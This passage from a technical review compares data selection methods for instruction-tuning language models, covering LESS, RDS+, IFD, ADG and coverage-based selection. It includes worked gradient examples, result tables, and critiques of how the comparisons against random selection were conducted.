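The right-hand side contains the dot product of the two gradients. When the dot product is positive, training on z should lower the loss on z′. Suppose a model has only two weights, the target's gradient is (1, 0), and the training example's gradient is (4, 3). The dot product is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the training example should lower the target loss by about 0.04.

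Pruthi and colleagues used this estimate in 2020 to find mislabeled training data. Xia and colleagues had to change it before using it to rank a pool of examples.

### Adapting the estimate to instruction tuning

Instruction tuning normally uses the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step for each weight. Weights whose gradients are usually large therefore move less than they would if Adam followed the raw gradient. LESS replaces the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take, written Γ. It leaves the target's gradient unchanged because that still gives the slope of the target loss.

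The Adam correction helps, but most of the gain over random selection remains without it. In a test with Llama-2-7B, the average score on MMLU, TydiQA and BBH was 50.5 with the correction, 49.7 without it and 46.0 with random selection.

More seriously, the dot product favors short responses. The gradient for a response is an average over its tokens, and in a long response the tokens' gradients partly cancel out. Short responses therefore tend to have larger gradients, which produce large dot products even when their direction is somewhat wrong. LESS instead uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

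The target gradient is again (1, 0), and two candidates have gradients (4, 3) and (0.96, 0.28). Their dot products with the target are 4 and 0.96, so the first ranks higher by dot product. But the first has a length of 5, so its cosine with the target is 4/5 = 0.8, while the second has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.96. The second ranks higher by cosine because it points more nearly in the target's direction.

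When Xia and colleagues selected data for TydiQA using dot products, the chosen responses averaged 20 tokens and the model scored 52.3, slightly below random selection. With cosines, the chosen responses averaged 44 tokens and the score rose to 56.2. The selected responses can still be short when the task needs short answers. For MMLU, where the answer is a letter, they averaged 15 tokens, compared with 105 in a random sample. A rule that always takes the longest responses would presumably do badly on MMLU.

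### Warm-up, compression and subtasks

The estimate depends on the model's weights during training, and those depend on which examples LESS selects. To avoid this circularity, LESS first trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saves a copy after each. This warm-up also supplies the running averages that Adam needs. LESS then computes the cosine for each of the four copies and sums the cosines, weighted by the learning rate.

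Skipping the warm-up removes almost all of the benefit. Selecting with gradients from the untuned Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 with the standard warm-up. Warming up on the entire pool raised the average to 50.5 but took far more compute.

A gradient for every weight of a 7B model would have billions of numbers. LESS reduces this in two steps:

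1. It trains with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds small matrices of new ones. For Llama-2-7B this leaves 135 million weights to train, less than 2% of the model.
2. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s that shrinks it to 8,192 numbers. A mathematical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, implies that such random projections tend to preserve dot products approximately.

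The compressed gradients for 270,000 examples, computed with each of four copies of the model, take up 17.7 gigabytes. The full LoRA gradients would take up nearly 300 terabytes at the same precision.

Many benchmarks consist of subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU or the languages of TydiQA. LESS averages the gradients of the few target examples in each subtask j and calculates the influence of z on that subtask. An example's final score is its highest influence on any of them:

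$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\left(\bar\nabla\ell(D_j;\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\right)$$

Here D_j is the set of target examples for the subtask, θ_i is the model after pass i of the warm-up, and η̄_i is the average learning rate during that pass. Because the score is the maximum over subtasks, an example that helps only with Bengali can outrank one that helps a little with every language. However, the rule does not guarantee each language a share of the selection.

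### What LESS achieved with 5% of the data

The pool combined FLAN, reasoning problems with worked solutions, and two sets of human-written requests and answers (Dolly and Open Assistant). Xia and colleagues selected 5% of it separately for each benchmark and repeated the runs with three random seeds. The table gives average scores.

| Model | MMLU: full / random 5% / LESS 5% | TydiQA: full / random 5% / LESS 5% | BBH: full / random 5% / LESS 5% |
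|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 / 46.5 / 50.2 | 54.0 / 52.7 / 56.2 | 43.2 / 38.9 / 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.5 / 53.4 / 54.0 | 54.3 / 53.0 / 54.6 | 50.8 / 47.0 / 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 60.0 / 61.8 | 57.7 / 56.9 / 60.3 | 53.0 / 54.5 / 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by between 0.6 and 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five. On MMLU, though, the two stronger models scored higher before any instruction tuning (55.3 for Llama-2-13B and 62.4 for Mistral-7B), so for them selection mainly limited the loss from training on this pool.

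LESS uses examples of the target task, which gives it an advantage over random selection, so Xia and colleagues compared it with other methods that use the same examples. The best of these, BM25, ranks training examples by the words they share with the target and needs much less compute. With Llama-2-7B, BM25 scored 47.6 on MMLU, 52.7 on TydiQA and 39.8 on BBH, 1.7 to 3.5 points below LESS. RDS, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, did worse than random selection on all three, though other researchers later got a different result with the same idea.

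One example suggests that gradients can pick up the type of task when word overlap misses it. For a Bengali question about a passage of text, BM25's top choice was a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and RDS's was a Bengali hate-speech classification task. LESS selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers, which matched the task but not the language.

In another experiment, LESS scored 21.0 on GSM8K, compared with 17.0 for random selection and 30.5 for training on the full pool. The pool contained many worked mathematics problems, and Xia and colleagues think 5% was too small a share of them.

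### Reusing a selection, and the limits of the method

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single A100, a data-center GPU, in addition to the warm-up. After that, selecting data for a new task takes less than a minute, so the initial computation is easier to justify for someone with many target tasks.

Examples selected with one model sometimes work well for training another. Trained on examples selected with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B scored 54.6 on MMLU, 57.5 on TydiQA and 49.9 on BBH, and Mistral-7B scored 60.6, 61.7 and 56.0. Both models did about as well as when the examples were selected with the model itself, and better on TydiQA. But when TydiQA data for Llama-2-7B was selected with three smaller models from another family, Pythia, the scores were 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random selection. Xia and colleagues say it is unpredictable whether such transfers will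 succeed, particularly between models of very different ability.

The LESS paper also acknowledges a problem that Deita's filter addresses. LESS estimates the effect of each example separately and assumes that the effects add up. Two copies of a high-scoring example therefore count as twice the improvement, although the second probably teaches the model little.

The other difficulty is that LESS selects examples that should lower the loss, while users care about correct answers. When Xia and colleagues tracked loss and accuracy during training, a lower loss on the target examples did not always bring higher accuracy. They suspect that the link is weakest for tasks with long answers, where averaging the gradient over every token may also obscure what the model would learn from the example.

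## October 2024 to 2026: other researchers compare the methods with random selection

The groups that invented these methods also chose the pools, budgets and benchmarks for testing them. In October 2024, other researchers reran several of the methods against random selection in two papers, and most of the advantage disappeared. Later studies again found some advantage, mainly for targeted selection.

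### Ten thousand examples from much larger pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six selection methods, including LESS and IFD, with random selection from two large pools. (Their first author is not the Xia who led the LESS paper.) OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat supplied about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. From each pool, they selected 10,000 examples with each method and drew five random sets of the same size. They then trained two base models on every selection.

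The table shows averages over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check. IFEval counts twice because it has a strict and a loose score.

| Model and pool | Five random draws | LESS | IFD | Long examples within clusters | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.04 to 59.26 | 55.50 | 55.13 | 58.20 | 59.73 |
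| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.52 to 59.55 | 53.81 | 57.43 | 58.58 | 61.65 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.64 to 54.01 | 50.79 | 48.69 | 56.23 | 57.17 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 52.79 to 54.35 | 53.52 | 53.08 | 55.51 | 54.58 |

In three of the four settings, LESS and IFD both did worse than the worst random draw. In the fourth, both scored within the range of the random draws. Training on the whole pool beat every random draw in all four, so training on the smaller selections hurt performance.

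IFD had a low average score, but its results were mixed. With Qwen2 and OpenHermes, its selection produced the best HumanEval score of any method, 68.48, but an MMLU score of 56.70, about 11 points below the random draws. The instructions it picked were short, averaging 42 tokens.

The fifth column shows a rule that Xia and colleagues tried themselves. They grouped the pool into clusters and took long examples from each, in proportion to the cluster's size. With Llama-3, this beat the best random draw by 2.2 points on OpenHermes and 1.2 on WildChat. With Qwen2, it did no better than random selection. They suggest that long texts help weaker base models most.

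For LESS, IFD and two other methods, they also tried picking the highest-scoring examples within each cluster. This usually helped, but none of the eight resulting models beat the average of the random draws. The added variety seems to have offset some of the harm from selecting by score.

Xia and colleagues ran a significance test on each method, got p-values between 0.30 and 0.92, and concluded that none of the methods beats random selection. But a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to detect a difference. This test could hardly have detected one, so the ranges in the table are much better evidence. It appears to pool the raw scores from all the benchmarks, which run from about 40 on IFEval to over 80 on GSM8K, so differences between benchmarks hide differences between methods. If a method scored five points above the random average on every benchmark with Qwen2 and WildChat,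 a very large gain, comparing its six scores with the 30 from the random draws would still give a p-value of about 0.15.

The comparison is also unfair to LESS, which needs examples of the task the user cares about. Xia and colleagues wanted a model for general use, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. LESS therefore selected data to help the model imitate the pool, which is not what the benchmarks measured.

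They left out AlpaGasus and Deita because grading so many examples with a strong model is expensive. That is a fair reason to omit AlpaGasus but a weaker one for Deita, which uses trained scorers to avoid this expense. They also didn't use chat benchmarks, where AlpaGasus, Cherry LLM and Deita had reported their clearest gains.

### Results that change with the dataset, budget and benchmark

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested AlpaGasus, Deita, Cherry LLM and the longest-response rule. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, only Deita consistently beat random selection, and its lead was smaller at 10,000 examples than at 5,000.

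The ranking of the other methods changed from one setting to the next. On Dolly, a pool of 15,000 examples written by people, Cherry LLM was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000. Someone who chose a method in a trial with 5,000 examples would therefore have chosen the wrong one for 10,000. Some of this change must be noise, since any two selections of 10,000 from 15,000 share at least 5,000 examples.

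The choice of benchmark mattered as much. Random selection came last on MMLU, but its average score across seven tasks was competitive. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can identify which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every smaller selection, random or not. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, but a method's score on one was a poor predictor of its score on the other.

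One of their baselines suggests that the methods do find useful examples. It was a random sample of only the examples that none of the methods had selected, and it usually did worse than all the others. An ordinary random sample may already contain enough of the good examples.

Diddee and Ippolito also estimated that scoring Alpaca costs $111 in rented computing with Cherry LLM, $34 in rented computing with Deita, and $13 in OpenAI fees with AlpaGasus. Training on all of Alpaca cost $16. Scoring with GPT-2, as in Superfiltering, would make Cherry LLM far cheaper, but selection can save little money on a pool this small.

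### RDS+: comparing the model's internal representations

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave targeted selection methods between 8 and 500 examples for each of seven target tasks. RDS+ did best. It was their version of the representation-based selection that had performed poorly in the LESS paper.

RDS+ runs every example through the model and combines the last layer's outputs for its L tokens, the hidden states h₁ to h_L, into one embedding:

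$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

For a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so their hidden states can reflect more of the text. RDS+ then calculates the cosine similarity between every example in the pool and every example of the task. It cycles through the task examples, adding the most similar remaining pool example for each, until it reaches the budget. This round-robin rule prevents a few task examples from determining most of the selection.

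Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples separately for each task and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They made these selections both from a pool of 5.8 million examples and from a random subset of it containing 200,000.

| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool | AlpacaEval, 200,000 / 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 18.4 / 15.1 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 33.2 / 29.0 |
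| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 45.9 / 44.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | 37.9 / not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 42.3 / 53.5 |

RDS+ gained four points when selecting from a larger pool, but IFD lost three, even though a larger pool contains more good examples and should make selection easier. The researchers didn't run LESS on the larger pool because computing gradients for 5.8 million examples was beyond their budget.

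On the smaller pool, IFD had the highest AlpacaEval score but one of the lowest averages. The gap was even wider when the researchers selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks at once. IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, above the 54.4 of TÜLU 2, a hand-built mixture of the same size. But on SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 81.5 for random selection. Some of that drop may come from correct but long-winded answers, because SQuAD compares a model's wording with a short reference answer.

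### Why RDS+ beat LESS

The older version of RDS used only the last token's hidden state. When Ivison and colleagues went back to that, the average score fell from 46.4 to 45.4, still above LESS's 44.2. The newer version's better averaging of hidden states therefore explains less than half of its lead over LESS.

The choice of tasks explains more. In Ivison and colleagues' results, LESS still beats RDS+ on the LESS paper's main benchmarks (MMLU, TydiQA and BBH), with an average of 48.7 to 47.3. It scores higher on TydiQA (57.5 to 52.3) and slightly lower on the other two. RDS+ leads overall because of other tasks, mainly coding, where it scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. The coding difference accounts for 1.7 of the 2.2 points between their overall averages, and it comes from one training run per method and a test of 148 problems.

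### When the extra computation pays off

RDS+ has to run the model on the whole pool before training starts. By Ivison and colleagues' formula, choosing D examples from a pool of P takes P/(3D) times as much computation as training on them. With a pool of 5.8 million, choosing 10,000 examples takes about 194 times as much computation as training on them, and choosing 326,000 takes about six times as much.

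They found that RDS+ starts to beat random selection at equal total compute when it selects about 326,000 examples or more. The same compute would be enough to train on roughly 2.3 million random examples. The compute formula seems to include two passes over the pool when one should be enough, so the real break-even point may be lower.

With 326,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 50.9 across the seven tasks, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection, and matched training on the entire pool. On a newer pool, with Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 selected examples, its lead over random selection was smaller, 76.1 to 74.7.

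These gains depend partly on having examples of the right tasks. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from Arena Hard, a general chat benchmark, as the target, RDS+ still averaged 50.4 on the first pool. On the newer pool, it averaged 67.3, more than seven points below random selection.

### Gradients or hidden states?

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) reached conclusions more favorable to LESS in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They pointed out that LESS and RDS+ differ both in how they represent examples and in how they use the similarities between them to pick examples, so the researchers varied one of these at a time.

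To compare representations, they ranked a pool by similarity to the task examples, cut the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. If a representation works well, the loss on the task examples should be lowest for the closest band and rise steadily as similarity falls. Only LESS's gradients reliably produced this pattern. With RDS+, the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss.

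This test suits LESS, which is designed to lower the loss on exactly those examples. Benchmark accuracy also followed LESS's ranking on four of five tasks. But in the closest band, examples picked by an ordinary embedding model led to higher accuracy than LESS's on four of the five tasks, despite a higher loss. The LESS paper had already warned that lower loss does not always mean better answers.

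With larger selections of up to 10,000 examples and the round-robin rule for every representation, LESS was best on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Random selection usually did worse at small budgets but often caught up as the budget grew. Picking the examples most similar to any one task example, which is close to what LESS originally did, was consistently worse than round-robin on three tasks.

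Nayak and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the shrinking gains. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the advantage over random selection, with a leading term proportional to

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where B is the budget and d is the number of dimensions of the representation. The term does fall as B grows, but LESS's compressed gradients have 8,192 dimensions. Going from 500 examples to 10,000 would then lower it by less than 0.04%. The theorem can explain the observed decline only if the gradients effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, which the researchers think is possible.

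Nayak and colleagues used the same 200,000-example pool, main model and round-robin rule as Ivison and colleagues, so none of those can explain why their results favor gradients and Ivison and colleagues' favor hidden states. But they changed the tasks, dropping SQuAD and AlpacaEval, where RDS+ had beaten LESS, and adding MMLU-Pro, where LESS did well. They also averaged three training runs per method, while Ivison and colleagues used one, and tested budgets as small as 500 examples. The strongest results for RDS+ came from the 5.8-million-example pool, on which nobody has run LESS.

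The evidence for selecting examples by gradients is weaker with newer data. When Nayak and colleagues used a more recent pool, Dolci Instruct, LESS still predicted the loss well, but RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat it on accuracy. In some settings, training on even the best selection did not improve the model's performance.

### New evidence for general-purpose selection in 2026

Most people who tune a general assistant don't have a short list of target tasks. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that selection can help them. Its method, ADG, has the model answer each instruction five times with a lot of randomness, and gives the instruction a high score if the answers are far apart and differ in several directions. ADG then sorts the pool into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring instructions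 from each.

They selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools of 52,000 to 100,000. One of the pools, CoT, contains worked reasoning examples. They ran every method five times, including random selection, and averaged the scores, which cover reasoning, knowledge and coding.

| Model and pool | Random | IFD | ADG | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.06 | 48.92 | 50.85 | 47.15 |
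| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WizardLM | 48.03 | 50.19 | 51.73 | 49.55 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CoT | 38.65 | 44.30 | 45.11 | 40.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alpaca-GPT4 | 66.76 | 67.24 | 69.06 | 64.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, WizardLM | 64.74 | 64.13 | 67.64 | 63.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoT | 60.13 | 61.84 | 62.71 | 59.42 |

ADG beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points. IFD beat it in five of six settings, and Superfiltering beat it in all six. IFD did much better here than in the earlier comparisons. One likely reason is that 10,000 examples are 10% to 19% of these pools but only 1% of OpenHermes, so choosing examples with extreme scores is less likely to fill the selection with one odd kind of text. These pools are also less varied, so a narrow selection loses less variety.

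The result is harder to interpret because both models had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment. Also, with Qwen2.5, training on a random 10,000 examples beat training on the whole pool every time, which suggests that the extra training was doing harm and that the better methods may partly be limiting that harm. The main results don't include the models' scores before the extra training, which would show whether it harmed them.

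ADG is also very sensitive to its settings. With Llama-3 and Alpaca-GPT4, 1,000 clusters gave 50.85, but 200, 500 and 2,000 clusters gave 45.23, 46.23 and 45.91, about the same as random selection. Such a sharp peak suggests that the settings were tuned to the benchmarks. ADG also won in the other five cases with the same settings, but on the same six benchmarks.

Han and Huang put each candidate into the prompt as a worked example and measure how much it lowers the IFD scores of related instructions. Their main experiments lack a random baseline, but they found that difficult examples are seldom the most helpful by this measure. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top 10% by IFD and the top 10% by helpfulness in the prompt overlapped by 10.1%, about as much as two random selections would.

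### Coverage instead of difficulty

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, argue that random selection is hard to outperform because it covers the whole range of the data, while difficulty scores pick from a narrow part of it. They tested five such scores with two models on three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. One of the five scores, PVI, is closely related to IFD, which they didn't test. PVI compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without the question.

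To measure coverage, they grouped each dataset into clusters and checked how closely a selection matched the full dataset's share of examples in each cluster. Poorer coverage was associated with lower accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. These figures probably overstate the effect because they combine selections of different sizes, and larger selections tend to have better coverage and higher accuracy.

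Pandia and colleagues tested coverage directly by making as many clusters as they wanted examples and drawing one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of data, with OLMo 2 7B and five subset sizes. Across MMLU, BBH and HumanEval, coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. On MMLU it was better at every size, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On HumanEval it scored 4.7 points lower than random selection with 5% of the data and 2.7 points higher with 25%.

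So the method gives a modest improvement over random selection when the pool is a mixture. This also fits with ADG, which uses clusters to enforce coverage and a score only to choose examples within them. Pandia and colleagues tried that combination with perplexity as the score and found no gain, so the choice of score still matters.

### Reasoning data

Models that reason at length before answering learn partly from examples with long written-out reasoning, and it is unclear whether selection works any better on such examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested this while training models to reason in Greek. They scored each example on signs of real problem-solving, such as noticing a mistake and going back, and kept the top 15,607 of 62,562. The resulting model scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for an equal number of random examples and 69.5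 for the full set. They conclude that selection "does nothing", but their data can't support that. When they repeated another training run three times and changed only the random seed, the scores ranged from 68.7 to 76.4, so selection could have helped or hurt by several points without showing up in a single run. They had also discarded newly generated reasoning that led to a wrong answer, which removed some of the worst examples before the comparison.
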